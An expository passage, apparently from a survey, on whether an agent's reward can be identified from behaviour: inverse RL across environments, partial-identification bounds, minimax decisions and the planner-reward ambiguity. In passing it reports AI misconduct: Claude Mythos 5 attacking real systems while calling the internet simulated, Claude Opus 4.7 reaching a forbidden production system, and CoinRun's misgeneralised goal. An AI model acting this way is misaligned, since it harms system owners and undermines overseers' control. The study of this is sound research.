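One example is an agent on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it is equally likely to land one square to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these landings, and another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for either diagonal. Both give an average of 1 for choosing "right", so we can't tell them apart from the agent's behaviour. If the floor stops being slippery, "right" earns 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

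These rewards depend on where the agent lands, whereas those in our two-state example depend only on the state and the action. But shaping causes a similar problem in our example. If "move" fails in A one time in a hundred, the second reward contains an additional −0.09 for moving, which hardly affects behaviour. If w(B) were 1,000 instead of 10, it would be −9. But the agent would then lose about 900 on entering B and gain about 1,000 on leaving it, and an analyst may have good reason to rule out such large rewards. Limiting the size of rewards thus makes predictions for similar environments more reliable. The theorem describes the worst case without such a limit.

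A small change in the discount factor can have the same effect. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 is indifferent to a loan that gives it 90 now and takes back 100 at the next step, so we can't tell from its behaviour whether its reward function includes such loans. If its discount factor falls to 0.89, the loan is worth 1 to it, and one a thousand times larger is worth 1,000.

### Learning from a second environment

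When equivalent rewards disagree about a new environment, an observer who can see the agent there can find out which is right. In the two-state example, let d be w(B) − w(A). Every reward that fits the original record then has a gap of

r(A, move) − r(A, stay) = −0.9d

Once "move" stops working in A, both actions leave the agent there with the same future, so the log-odds of choosing "move" in A equal this gap. If the agent still chooses it half the time, d is 0 and the first reward is right. If it does so 29 per cent of the time, the log-odds are about −0.9 and d is 1. If it almost never does, with log-odds of −9, d is 10 and the second reward is right. Only the level of reward remains unknown.

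Paying the agent a known bonus for moving would not have helped, because every reward in the family predicts the same response. In the coffee shop, by contrast, price changes revealed what the analyst wanted to know. If the company lowers the fee for opening a wholesale account, it can learn how much its purchasing agent minds paying. But to learn whether the agent values opening an account for its own sake, the company has to change the consequences of applying, for example by letting some applications fail after the agent has paid.

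The second environment can also be used to test whether one reward function explains the agent's choices in both. If d is 10, the agent should choose "move" in B 16 per cent of the time. If the agent chooses "move" half of the time in B but almost never in A, no single reward function fits both environments, given the logit rule and a discount factor of 0.9.

Cao and colleagues prove the general result. They call two environments value-distinguishing if the equation

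w(s) − γE[w(s′) | s,a] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′) | s,a]

can hold for every state and action only when w or w̃ is constant. The left-hand side is shaping in the first environment and the right-hand side is shaping in the second. If the two can coincide, there is a change in the reward that affects behaviour in neither environment. If they can't, the agent's policies in both environments identify its reward up to a constant, provided that some reward fits both. With n states and k actions there are nk equations and only 2n unknowns, so the condition usually holds when the actions have sufficiently varied effects.

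Cao and colleagues warn that if the condition only just holds, errors in the estimated policies and transition probabilities can lead to large errors in the reward. This is weak identification again, as with the ten-cent price change. Suppose that in the second environment "move" fails in A only one time in a hundred. If d is 10, the agent's probability of choosing "move" in A falls from 50 to about 49 per cent, and an analyst would need more than 6,000 choices there to distinguish this from no change. If "move" fails every time, a few dozen choices are enough.

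An analyst can use two different discount factors in place of two sets of transition probabilities. In the simplest case, one agent has the same rewards as the other but a discount factor of 0, so its choices reveal the present reward of each action relative to the others. The analyst would have to find two agents with the same rewards but different discount factors, or one agent whose discount factor changes while its rewards stay the same.

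The analyst may not need a second environment if the task has a known end and the analyst knows the discount factor. The agent's second-to-last choice depends on how good it expects the last state to be, so that choice shows how it compares A with B. Cao and colleagues prove that this identifies the reward up to a constant if the agent can reach every state and its actions differ enough in how much time they lead it to spend in each. The reward also has to stay the same over time, and the analyst has to know any reward for the final outcome. Some tasks cannot meet these conditions. For example, an agent that has to alternate between day and night gets the same number of days whatever it does, so its choices can't reveal whether it prefers day to night.

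### Environments that differ without adding information

Suppose that each week supplies are either cheap or expensive, and the purchasing agent can either buy or wait. Its choice doesn't affect next week's price, so its future prospects are the same either way, and the log-odds of buying equal the difference between the two immediate rewards. In one market, prices switch once every ten weeks on average, and in another, once every two weeks. From the first market we learn how much the agent prefers buying to waiting in each type of week. The agent behaves identically in the second, so we learn nothing more there. We can't learn from either market how much better off the agent is in a cheap week than in an expensive one.

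An analyst who knows the transition probabilities can discover this before observing anyone. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition of Cao and colleagues into a calculation. For each action a, write the matrix

[ I − γ₁T₁ₐ | I − γ₂T₂ₐ ]

where I is the identity matrix and T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ contain the action's transition probabilities in the two environments. Then stack these matrices on top of one another. With n states, the result has 2n columns. The two environments identify the reward up to a constant if, and only if, its rank, the number of columns that are independent of one another, is 2n − 1. In the two-state example, the rank has to be 3. It is 3 when "move" stops working in A, but only 2 for the pair of markets.

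Rolland and colleagues tested this in simulations. All 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and five actions had the required rank of 35. On a grid of 100 squares, they varied how often the agent slipped to a random neighbouring square instead of moving in its chosen direction. They could recover the reward up to a constant using either two slipping rates, 20 and 40 per cent, or a single slipping rate with two discount factors.

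Real environments usually contain a variable, like the weekly price, that changes independently of the agent and the rest of the state. Rolland and colleagues prove that a single such variable prevents an analyst from identifying the full reward, no matter how many environments the analyst observes. For example, an agent may like windy days, but if it can't affect the wind, this preference never influences its choices.

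However, prediction can still be possible when the reward is not identified. When Rolland and colleagues added wind to the grid, four environments with different wind patterns did not identify the reward, and a fifth did not help. Yet those four were enough to predict the best policy under a new wind pattern. Similarly, two versions of a model of a firm's investment, with different amounts of random variation in productivity, gave a rank of 552, but identification required 799. The two versions were still enough to predict the firm's policy when productivity varied far more than in either.

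Their theorem shows that two observed environments determine the agent's behaviour in a third exactly when observing it in the third would not narrow down the reward any further. So if every reward that fits the observations predicts the same behaviour in a new environment, a tester can be confident about what the agent will do there, but will learn little about its reward by trying that environment. To learn more, the tester would need an environment where the prediction could go badly wrong.

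A change of environment might also make an unidentified preference begin to matter. Whether the purchasing agent likes cheap weeks has no effect on its choices while it can't influence prices. If the company later lets it negotiate with suppliers, the preference could affect how hard it bargains, and the company couldn't learn of the preference from records made before the change.

Assumptions about the form of the reward can make up for some of the missing variation. In the investment model, the firm's true reward was its sales plus the value of its capital minus its investment. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was some weighted sum of those three quantities, the same two environments were enough to identify the weights exactly. This assumption requires the analyst to know in advance which quantities the agent cares about.

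All these results assume that the analyst knows the agents' policies. If the analyst also has to estimate the transition probabilities, small errors can make a matrix appear to have the required rank when it does not. Rolland and colleagues therefore derive a margin of safety, which grows with the error in the estimates.

### Choosing which environments to try

A tester can create a useful change instead of waiting for one. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a tester who can freely set the transition probabilities needs very few experiments. They assume that the agent's reward depends only on its state and that the agent always takes a best action.

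The tester first looks for the best state. In each experiment, the tester divides the remaining candidates into pairs and lets the agent choose between the two states in each pair, which eliminates half of them. The tester finds the worst state in a similar way. For every other state, the tester then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability p and to the best state otherwise. The tester raises p if the agent prefers the gamble and lowers it if the agent prefers to stay. When the agent is indifferent, the state's reward equals the average reward of the gamble. One environment can contain such a gamble for every state, so about 27 experiments are enough to determine the reward of each of 1,000 states to within 1 per cent of the gap between the best and the worst.

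A tester can't offer most agents such gambles, so Amin and Singh also consider one who can only build walls in a maze. Suppose an agent always takes the shortest route to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value a second square y slightly less than x. In their example, the agent goes to y instead when x is at least 11 steps away and y is no more than 4, which reveals that it values both squares and roughly how much.

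To choose mazes, their method tracks all the rewards that fit the behaviour so far, then picks the maze guaranteed to rule out the largest share of them, whatever the agent does. They tested it on simulated agents in a grid of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's estimated value averaged 0.27. With randomly chosen mazes, it was at best 0.97 and seemed to have stopped improving. The lowest error from a single maze was more than 5, so even random mazes helped considerably.

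To rule out rewards like this, a tester needs to know how the agent chooses. Amin and Singh assume that the agent never makes a mistake, so a single mistake could lead the tester to rule out its true reward. Under the logit rule, a mistake would only make that reward seem less likely.

### Adversarial IRL and the injured ant

Another approach is to use demonstrations from only one environment to learn a reward that works in new ones. In adversarial imitation learning, one program imitates the demonstrator while a second, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish the imitation from the demonstrations. The imitator uses the discriminator's output as a reward and improves until its behavior is indistinguishable from the demonstrator's. As Rawat and Rust explain, this reward depends on how often the demonstrator visits each state, which in turn depends on the transition probabilities. The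 reward is therefore tied to the environment of the demonstrations.

In 2018, Fu and colleagues proposed adversarial IRL, which gives the discriminator a particular structure:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s,a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function h is meant to absorb the shaping, so that g contains only the reward. Adversarial IRL was tested on a simulated four-legged robot, known as an ant, by disabling two of its legs after the demonstrations. Rawat and Rust report that the ant trained with the older method failed completely, while the one trained with the reward from adversarial IRL learned a new, crawling gait.

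The crawling ant shows that the learned reward remained useful after a large change in what the ant's actions did. The reward need not have been exactly right, though, since any reward that mainly favoured progress would probably have led to some kind of crawl. The proof that g recovers the true reward holds only under Kang's conditions, such as a reward that depends only on the state. Otherwise a change in h can offset a change in g. A reward for forward movement may come close to depending only on the state, but consumers' rewards nearly always depend on the action too, because buying something costs money.

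Lee and colleagues (2026), whose work Rawat and Rust also describe, replace the state-only assumption with an anchor. They studied people who read serial fiction online and decide after each chapter whether to pay for the next. Readers can always quit, so the researchers used quitting as the anchor and set its reward, and the reward for everything after it, to zero. This fixes h, so the method can estimate a reward for reading that depends on the chapter's text. They used the estimates to predict the effects of different pricing plans and concluded that publishers would earn more by charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free. These predictions depend on the assumption that quitting is worth zero, which is doubtful for readers who might come back.

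### Prompts and tools as new environments

A language model's circumstances are much easier to change than those of a firm or a bus company. A tester can rewrite the model's prompt or replace its tools and then run it thousands of times. But the results on multiple environments apply only if the model's reward stays the same, the model adapts to the change, and the tester knows how the transition probabilities have changed. Rolland and colleagues suggest that one agent in a changing environment could take the place of several agents, but only if the first two conditions hold.

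Changing what an existing tool does comes closest to meeting these conditions. If the purchasing agent's tool for opening accounts starts to fail, the same action has different consequences, as when "move" stopped working in A. A new tool is less suitable because it adds an action whose reward is also unknown.

Prompts are harder to classify. "Accounts now take a week to open" describes the environment, so it should affect only what the agent expects. "Keep costs down" is an instruction and may change what the agent is trying to achieve. Many prompts both describe the environment and give instructions. For example, the notice to Claude Opus 4.7 said that it had reached a production system and that access was forbidden.

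The tester could avoid deciding between these by treating the prompt as part of the state, since the model sees it. But the model may then have a different reward under every prompt. Each new prompt would add as many unknowns as the first, and observing the model under one prompt would not help the tester infer its reward under another. To learn from a second prompt, the tester has to assume that some part of the prompt changes the model's expectations without changing its reward. This is an exclusion restriction, like the one for the length of a wholesale account, and the tester has to justify it for the particular wording.

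The agent may also fail to adapt to the new environment. The theorems assume that it has found its best policy in each environment, but a language model usually gets no further training when its tools change. It has to work out the consequences from what it reads and the results of its actions. If the purchasing agent doesn't notice that applications now fail, it will keep applying as often as before. A tester who assumed that it had noticed would conclude that d is 0, whatever its true value. The tester could reduce this risk by letting the agent experience several failures before recording its choices. The tester could also ask the agent what it expects to happen, although a model's stated beliefs don't always match its actions.

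The tester can check these assumptions together by using some environments to estimate the reward and another to test it. Suppose the purchasing agent opens and closes accounts half of the time when applications always succeed, and almost never applies when they always fail. In the two-state model, d is then about 10. If one application in four now fails, the agent should apply 18 per cent of the time when it has no account and close its account 27 per cent of the time when it has one. The first two environments identify the reward up to a constant, so shaping could not explain a clearly different result. Either the agent's reward changed with the environment, or the agent did not adapt, or it does not choose by the logit rule with a discount factor of 0.9.

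## Situations that were never observed: assumed functional forms and bounds

The theorems on learning from several environments assume that the analyst knows the agent's policy in every state. A narrow record shows the policy only in the states that came up, and none of the states the purchasing agent faced included a harmful item.

In *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026) define the problem as recovering the reward only in states that the agent has some chance of reaching from its usual starting points. They call inference beyond those states ill-posed. Under the logit rule, an agent takes every available action occasionally, so an unlimited record would include every state that any sequence of its actions can lead to. It would still leave out states that no action leads to, such as the offer of a harmful item when all suppliers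 sell safe ones. A finite record also misses rare states. A state that occurs once in 100,000 purchases has about a 95 per cent chance of not appearing in a record of 5,000.

Their method estimates the choice-specific values Q by minimising the average, over the record, of

−log π(a|s) + 1[a = a₀] × (r(s,a₀) + γE[V(s′) | s,a₀] − Q(s,a₀))²

where π and V are the policy and state values that Q implies, and a₀ is an anchor action with a known reward. The first term is small when Q predicts the agent's choices well. The second applies only when the agent takes the anchor action, and it is zero when Q satisfies the Bellman equation there. Without the second term, the method would merely imitate the agent. Kang and colleagues prove that minimising both terms gives the right Q and the right reward in every state the agent can reach, without a separate estimate of the transition probabilities.

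Q can be a neural network, which will produce values for states outside the record as readily as for those inside it. The proof doesn't cover the values outside the record. They depend on how the network extrapolates from the data, which amounts to a functional form that nobody chose explicitly. The alternative is to assume less and accept a range of answers.

### A price outside the observed range

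The coffee shop sold a bag to 50 per cent of its customers at $2 and to 27 per cent at $3. Suppose it is now considering a price of $5. If we assume only that the share of buyers never rises with price, the share at $5 could be anything from 0 to 27 per cent. The table compares this range with the predictions of four formulas. Probit is like logit but with normally distributed random terms.

| Assumption | Share buying at $2.50 | Share buying at $5 |
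|---|---|---|
| Share never rises with price | 27% to 50% | 0% to 27% |
| Logit | 38% | 4.7% |
| Probit | 38% | 3% |
| Logit, using the logarithm of price | 37% | 9% |
| Straight line, stopping at zero | 38% | 0% |

All four formulas fit the observed shares exactly. Their predictions are nearly the same at $2.50, which lies between the observed prices, but differ at $5. Data from more customers at $2 and $3 would make each prediction more precise but wouldn't show which formula is right.

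The shop's pricing decision can also depend on the choice of assumption. At $3, the shop takes $81 from every 100 customers. All four formulas predict that it would take less than $50 at $5. But the weakest assumption allows for 27 per cent still buying at $5, which would bring in $135, so the shop can't use that assumption alone to decide whether to raise its price.

Some assumptions fall in between. The log-odds of buying fell by 1 when the price rose from $2 to $3. Suppose each further dollar lowers them by between half and twice that amount. The share buying at $5 is then between 0.7 and 12 per cent, and the shop would take at most $60. This answers the question without relying on any one formula, but we still have to defend the limits of a half and two.

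### What utility maximisation implies on its own

Bhattacharya (2020) notes in *The Empirical Content of Binary Choice Models* that economists often have too little price variation to estimate demand without assuming a functional form. He works out what follows if people can differ in any way, but each maximises utility and likes having more money. A customer with income y who faces a price p chooses between keeping y and having the product plus y − p. The share of buyers then can't rise when the price rises and income stays the same. It also can't rise when price and income go up by the same amount, because buyers are left with the same money as before while non-buyers have more. Apart from technical conditions, these assumptions imply nothing else about the share of buyers.

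The same conditions apply to work, with a wage in place of a price. Suppose people receive $800 a week if they work and $300 if they don't, and 60 per cent work. A reform gives everyone $100 and raises the tax on workers by $100. Workers still receive $800, but people who don't work now receive $400, so at most 60 per cent will work. If the reform instead raises the tax by $50, both groups gain, and the conditions allow any share from 0 to 100 per cent. Predicting the share who work under the second reform requires an assumption about how much people value leisure compared with income.

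When people divide a budget among several goods, the predictions come from revealed-preference inequalities. Suppose everyone spends $12 on coffee and tea. In one market a cup of coffee costs $1 and a cup of tea costs $2, and in another the prices are reversed. The two budget lines cross at four cups of each. Someone who buys fewer than four coffees in the first market could have afforded any combination on the second market's budget line that includes more than four coffees, with money left over. In the second market, that person's original choice costs less than $12, so they won't buy more than four coffees there.

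If 70 per cent of people buy fewer than four coffees in the first market, at most 30 per cent therefore buy more than four in the second. The average number of coffees in the second market is then at most 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.6, compared with an upper limit of 6 if we knew nothing about the first market. The lower limit is still zero.

Kitamura and Stoye (2019) extend this to any finite number of budgets in *Nonparametric Counterfactuals in Random Utility Models*. They cut each budget into patches at the points where it crosses the others, then list every pattern of choices among patches that one set of preferences could produce. A computer then finds the highest and lowest predictions among the mixtures of these patterns that reproduce the observed shares. The economist Charles Manski built on an early version of these results in a 2014 study of income taxes and people's preferences between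 income and leisure.

In this method, the data limit how many people choose each patch of a new budget, but not which point in the patch they choose. Budgets that barely differ therefore rule out little. Suppose we add a third market, where coffee costs $1 and tea $2.10. Its budget line crosses the second market's at about 4.1 coffees, almost where the first market's line did, so we still can't tell whether people who like coffee would buy five cups or six. A market with coffee at $1.60 and tea at $2 would be more useful because its line crosses the second market's at five. If all prices go up in the same proportion, the lines don't cross at all, and the inequalities rule out nothing.

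Real choices often break these inequalities slightly, and then no utility function fits and there are no bounds to report. Allen and Rehbeck (2020), in *Counterfactual and Welfare Analysis with an Approximate Model*, allow consumers to miss their best choice by up to ε dollars. They find the smallest ε that explains the data and assume that errors will be no larger at new prices. In their model, where income doesn't affect demand, a person who buys x₁ at price p₁ and x₂ at price p₂ must satisfy

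(p₂ − p₁)(x₂ − x₁) ≤ 2ε

If ε is 50 cents, someone who buys 10 litres of petrol at $2 will buy at most 11 litres at $3, but might buy up to 20 at $2.10. In data on American petrol purchases, Allen and Rehbeck found narrow bounds on how price changes affect consumers' welfare. How much they could conclude about the quantities bought depended on how heavily they smoothed the data. They acknowledge that the assumption about errors is questionable when the new setting is very different from the old one.

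### School vouchers in Washington

Data from a voucher programme in Washington, D.C. show how much these modelling choices matter. The programme offered children from poor families up to $7,500 towards tuition at participating private schools, and a lottery decided who received a voucher. Of the families that won, 69.8 per cent sent their child to a participating school, compared with 7.9 per cent of those that lost. *Estimating Welfare Effects in a Nonparametric Choice Model* (Kamat and Norris, 2020) estimated the voucher's value to families as the most they would pay for it.

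The lottery shows demand at only two sets of prices, with and without the voucher, but the voucher's value also depends on demand at the prices in between. Suppose there were only one private school, which charged $4,000, and that the voucher covered all of it. If q(p) is the share of families that would choose the school at price p, the average value of the voucher is

∫₀⁴⁰⁰⁰ q(p) dp

If the extra families would switch only once the school was free, this is 0.079 × $4,000, or about $316. If they would all switch for the smallest discount, it is 0.698 × $4,000, or about $2,792. We can't determine from the lottery which figure is closer to the truth.

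There were in fact 68 participating schools. Kamat and Norris assume that the voucher affects choices only through prices, and that a higher price at one school never reduces enrolment at another. They then add stronger assumptions:

| Assumption about demand | Average value of a voucher |
|---|---|
| No formula | $364 to $5,239 |
| Flexible polynomials in prices | $795 to $3,038 |
| Demand linear in every school's price | $1,769 to $1,873 |
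| Mixed logit, in which price sensitivity varies between families | $1,173 |

The last two rows both look precise, yet they differ by about $600. Someone who saw only one of them would have no reason to suspect that the answer depended so much on the formula. All the logit estimates were near the bottom of the widest range, so logit may understate how strongly families respond to price. Kamat and Norris cite similar findings in other markets, including a study of California health insurance buyers by Tebaldi and colleagues.

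In contrast, the programme's average net cost to the government is $150 whichever formula the analyst uses, because it depends only on where families enrolled at the two observed sets of prices. The cost is low because most families used the voucher at cheap schools, and the government saved what it would have spent on educating their children in public schools. Even the lowest value in the table is more than $150, so the analysis favours the voucher without assuming any formula for demand. Kamat and Norris set the government's saving at $5,355 per pupil, and their conclusion holds as long as the saving is at least slightly above $5,000.

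The answer is less certain for larger vouchers. Without a formula, the benefits of a voucher worth more than $7,500 might not cover its cost. With the polynomials, benefits exceed costs for every amount that Kamat and Norris considered, because the polynomials extend the smooth pattern from smaller vouchers to larger ones. The case for a larger voucher therefore depends on the assumption that demand changes smoothly with price, which the lottery did not test.

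### Bounds on an AI agent's decisions

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* derives bounds of this kind for AI agents. It assumes the observer can see what the agent is trying to achieve, such as a patient's recovery. The observer does not know the agent's internal model of the world, which determines what the agent expects from each decision once its environment changes. The observer can rule out a decision if, under every model that fits the agent's past behaviour, some other decision is better.

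The main assumption is that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision match what happens in the environment where the observer watched it. This is reasonable for an agent trained by reinforcement learning in that environment. The assumption doesn't determine what the agent expects in other environments.

Theorem 1 covers a change that fixes some variable Z at a value z for everyone. Let Y be 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise, and let P_d(z) be the share of past patients who had Z = z when the agent chose decision d. If the agent knows nothing else about the patient, the observer can rule out d* exactly when some other decision d satisfies

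P_d(z, Y=1) − [P_d*(z, Y=1) + 1 − P_d*(z)] > 0

The first term is the lowest recovery rate the agent could expect from d after the change. It counts only the patients who already had Z = z and recovered, as if nobody else would recover. The bracket is the highest rate the agent could expect from d*. It counts the same group for d*, plus everyone who had a different value of Z, as if all of them would recover. The observer can rule out d* only if the worst case for d is better than the best case for d*. When the agent has further information about a patient, the theorem also has to allow for the change affecting that information. Rare types of patient then make decisions harder to rule out.

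In the paper's example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure has two levels, and 40 per cent of the patients in training were at the first. Half of these patients recovered with A and all of them with B. The system will now treat people who take a second drug that keeps everyone at the first level. The system's estimate of the recovery rate for these people could be anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent with B, and from 20 to 80 per cent with A. The advantage of B over A could therefore be as low as −0.4, and that of A over B as low as −0.8. Neither lower bound is above zero, so the observer can't rule out either choice, even though B did better in training among patients at the first level.

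The paper gives two world models that agree about everything in training. In one, 80 per cent of the new patients recover with B and 20 per cent with A. In the other, 40 per cent recover with B and 80 per cent with A. Both are possible because most patients in training were at the other blood pressure level, and the data don't show how they would respond at the first. If 90 per cent had been at the first level, with the same recovery rates, the system would expect at least 90 per cent to recover with B and at most 55 per cent with A, so the observer could rule out A. With these recovery rates, more than two thirds of the patients would have to be at the first level for the observer to rule out A.

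If a kind of item never appeared in the record, P(z) is zero for it and both lower bounds are −1, the lowest possible value. So when we apply the theorem to the purchasing agent, it rules out nothing about harmful items, even if we know the agent's goal exactly.

Weaker assumptions about the agent widen the bounds in the medical example:

| Assumption | Lowest advantage of B over A | Lowest advantage of A over B |
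|---|---|---|
| Beliefs match training exactly, and the goal is recovery | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Beliefs may differ from training by up to 0.1 in total variation | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The goal is a proxy that agrees with recovery at least 90% of the time when patients recover | −0.64 | −0.82 |

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The third row allows for the kind of failure seen in CoinRun, where an agent learns a goal that coincided with the intended one during training. Without any assumption about how closely the proxy follows recovery, the bounds are −1 in both directions.

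The lower bounds are also −1 if the agent learns that something about a variable has changed but not how (Theorem 3). In that case, no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision. Knowing more about the new environment helps a little. If the agent learns only that 90 per cent of its new patients will be at the first blood pressure level, the lower bounds are −0.55 and −1. Observing the agent in several environments that each fix some of the relevant variables can narrow the bounds further.

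The theorems also require the agent to know which environment it is in. Claude Mythos 5 described the real internet as simulated while it attacked real systems. A bound on what it would do if it knew the internet was real might not have held for what it did.

### Choosing when many rewards fit

Someone who has to act on such a range needs a rule for doing so. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, suggest choosing the option x that solves

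min over x of [max over r in R of L(r, x)]

where R is the set of rewards that fit and L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. In other words, the analyst works out the worst loss that each option could lead to and takes the option for which it is smallest.

Lazzati and Metelli give the example of Alice, who cares which objects she passes on a three-lane road. The analyst wants to know how much more she would value always steering right than always steering left. With the values they gave her, the true difference is 0.39. They generated six pieces of feedback from her, consisting of demonstrations and comparisons. The rewards consistent with all six give differences ranging from −0.62 to 1.02. The best answer under their rule is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, half the worst error of an analyst who used an arbitrary reward from the set, who could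 be wrong by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback doesn't show which way Alice would rather steer.

The reward with the smallest worst-case error may not fit the data. If the data allowed a weight on harm of 0 or 6 but nothing in between, reporting 3 would limit the error to 3, even though the data rule out 3. That is reasonable if the aim is to avoid a large error, but it would describe the agent poorly.

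The company can apply the same rule to its purchasing agent. We know only that the agent would buy a harmful item that is two dollars cheaper at most 88 per cent of the time. Suppose each harmful purchase costs the company $50, and the company can pay an employee $1 per purchase to check the agent's choice and block anything harmful. If the cheaper item is harmful in one purchase out of ten, the worst expected loss without checks is 0.1 × 0.88 × $50 = $4.40 per purchase, so the company should pay for them. If it is harmful in one purchase out of a thousand, the worst expected loss is about 4 cents, and the checks aren't worth their cost. The company can make both decisions without knowing how much weight the agent gives to harm.

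### The case for functional forms

The bounds are often too wide for this to work well. The rule of Lazzati and Metelli gives most weight to the least favourable reward that the data allow, however implausible. If the company always assumes that its agent is indifferent to harm, it may spend years paying for checks on an agent that would never have bought a harmful item. The company could save that money by making an extra assumption, which is reasonable if other evidence supports it.

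The coffee shop might know that a similar shop nearby had charged prices from $1 to $6, and that the log-odds of buying there fell in a straight line as the price rose. That would be a good reason to use the logit prediction of 4.7 per cent at $5, even though the coffee shop has never charged $5 itself. The case for the formula then depends on evidence about the other shop, and on the assumption that the two shops' customers respond to price in the same way.

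An analyst can also test formulas before relying on them. Kamat and Norris rejected three of their formulas because these implied that the voucher would change enrolment in public schools and in non-participating private schools by the same amount. The voucher actually reduced enrolment in public schools by 61.3 percentage points and in non-participating private schools by 0.6. Bhattacharya's conditions provide another test. In a logit model where the log-odds of buying are γ₀ + γ₁p + γ₂y, both γ₁ and γ₁ + γ₂ must be zero or negative. If a fitted model has γ₁ = −0.5 and γ₂ = 0.7, no population of utility maximisers could behave as it predicts. A formula that passes these tests may still be wrong outside the observed range, where the analyst has no data to check it against.

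A formula for price can't supply the purchasing agent's weight on harm. Even someone who knows that the logit rule is right has to get η from another source. Brown and Young's scores for objects in a maze have a similar limit. The scores worked on pairs left out of the fitting, which is good evidence for using them on other pairs of the same objects, but there is no score for an object that the agents never met.

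For an AI system, evidence from elsewhere could come from its other versions. Suppose a developer trained ten earlier versions of the purchasing agent in the same way, offered each of them harmful items in realistic conditions, and found that all ten would pay at least five dollars to avoid one. If the current version is like them, and responds to price as its record suggests, it will buy a harmful item at most 5 per cent of the time when that item is two dollars cheaper, which is a far more useful limit than 88 per cent. The developer would need to show that no difference in the current version's training affects how it weighs harm, and ten versions are a small sample for judging that.

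## Assumptions that link preferences to choices

We can't infer preferences from choices without assuming something about how preferences produce choices. Most of the calculations so far have used the logit rule. Varying the prices or the options can test parts of this rule, such as whether the log-odds of buying fall in a straight line as the price rises, but no such variation can test the assumption that the agent tends to choose what it prefers.

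### Opposite preferences, identical choices

Doubling every utility and the noise scale σ leaves an agent's logit choice probabilities unchanged, and so does multiplying them all by −1. For example, the purchasing agent might have the utility −price − 6 × harm and a σ of 1. Or it might have the utility price + 6 × harm and a σ of −1, so that it likes high prices and harm but picks an option less often the more it likes it. When a harmful item is two dollars cheaper than a harmless one, both agents buy the harmful item 2 per cent of the time, and their choice probabilities also match for all other items and prices. Analysts exclude the second agent by requiring σ to be positive.

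Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem does not depend on the logit rule. They use "planner" for whatever turns an agent's reward into its behaviour, including its biases and mistakes. If −p is the planner that treats any reward as planner p would treat its negative, then p with reward R and −p with reward −R produce the same behaviour. For example, an agent that maximizes R behaves the same way as one that minimizes −R. More generally, any reward can explain any behaviour, because we can always define a planner that responds to that reward with that behaviour.

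A second environment can separate rewards that differ by shaping, but not these pairs, because they produce the same behavior in every environment. Someone who wants to act on the agent's reward therefore risks choosing a bad policy. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof by Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy we might choose, some reward makes it fall short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

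Choosing the simplest explanation may not be a reliable way to decide between (p, R) and (−p, −R). Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Going from (p, R) to (−p, −R) adds little more than two minus signs, so the two pairs are about equally complex. A strict preference for the shorter program might still select one of them, but which one could depend on the programming language. Some engineers describe a machine as maximising a reward, while others describe it as minimising a cost. In a language designed around costs, (p, R) might be the pair that needs the extra minus signs.

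Some pairs of a planner and a reward function are very simple but useless. In one, the reward is 1 for whatever the agent does in each state and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. In another, the reward is zero everywhere and the planner produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward. Both pairs only encode the behaviour, so their programs are hardly longer than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.

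The pair we want would separate an agent's preferences from its mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that for a human this pair is much more complex than the useless ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would have to state the size of every such effect and decide which effects count as mistakes, and people disagree about which ones do.

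This part of the argument is a conjecture. A reasonable objection is that if a person's preferences and biases produced the behaviour, the shortest program for the behaviour might have to describe them. The intended pair would then be about as simple as the useless ones. Nobody has settled this, but the opposite pair is about as simple as the intended pair either way.

### What background knowledge rules out

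In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won a game against the computer Deep Blue. His moves are consistent with trying to lose and failing, but it would be ridiculous to believe this of a champion playing for a large prize. Since ordinary background knowledge rules out this opposite pairing of goal and ability, one could conclude that it is only a philosophical curiosity.

But the same moves could reflect different preferences in another game. A parent who plays chess with a young child may try to lose but win anyway because the child misses every opportunity. We can tell these cases apart because we know about champions, parents and prize money, which we didn't learn from the moves. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people routinely infer each other's preferences, and conclude that people must share assumptions about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly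 rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that observation alone can't supply them.

People sometimes disagree about the assumptions. Suppose a smoker would keep smoking in every situation we could test, even if an effective treatment were available. The smoker may value smoking, or may be addicted and not value it at all. Observing more of the smoker's choices would not resolve the disagreement, because the answer depends on whether we count acting on an addiction as a preference or as a mistake.

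Language models have learned from a lot of writing about people's motives, so they could supply many of the normative assumptions needed to interpret human behaviour. We have less basis for such assumptions when the observed agent is an AI system. Its developers have reason to expect competence, because training favoured systems that did well at their tasks. But the CoinRun agent was also competent, and it used its skill to run to the right instead of getting the coin.

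Whether the opposite pair matters depends on what we want the reward for. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares preferences with physics, where two theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful, however unlikely one of them seems. The company could likewise predict its agent's purchases from either reward, as long as it pairs each reward with its own planner. Using a reward without its planner is dangerous, because a new agent trained to maximise price + 6 × harm would look for the most expensive and harmful items in the catalogue.

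### When the assumed rule is slightly wrong

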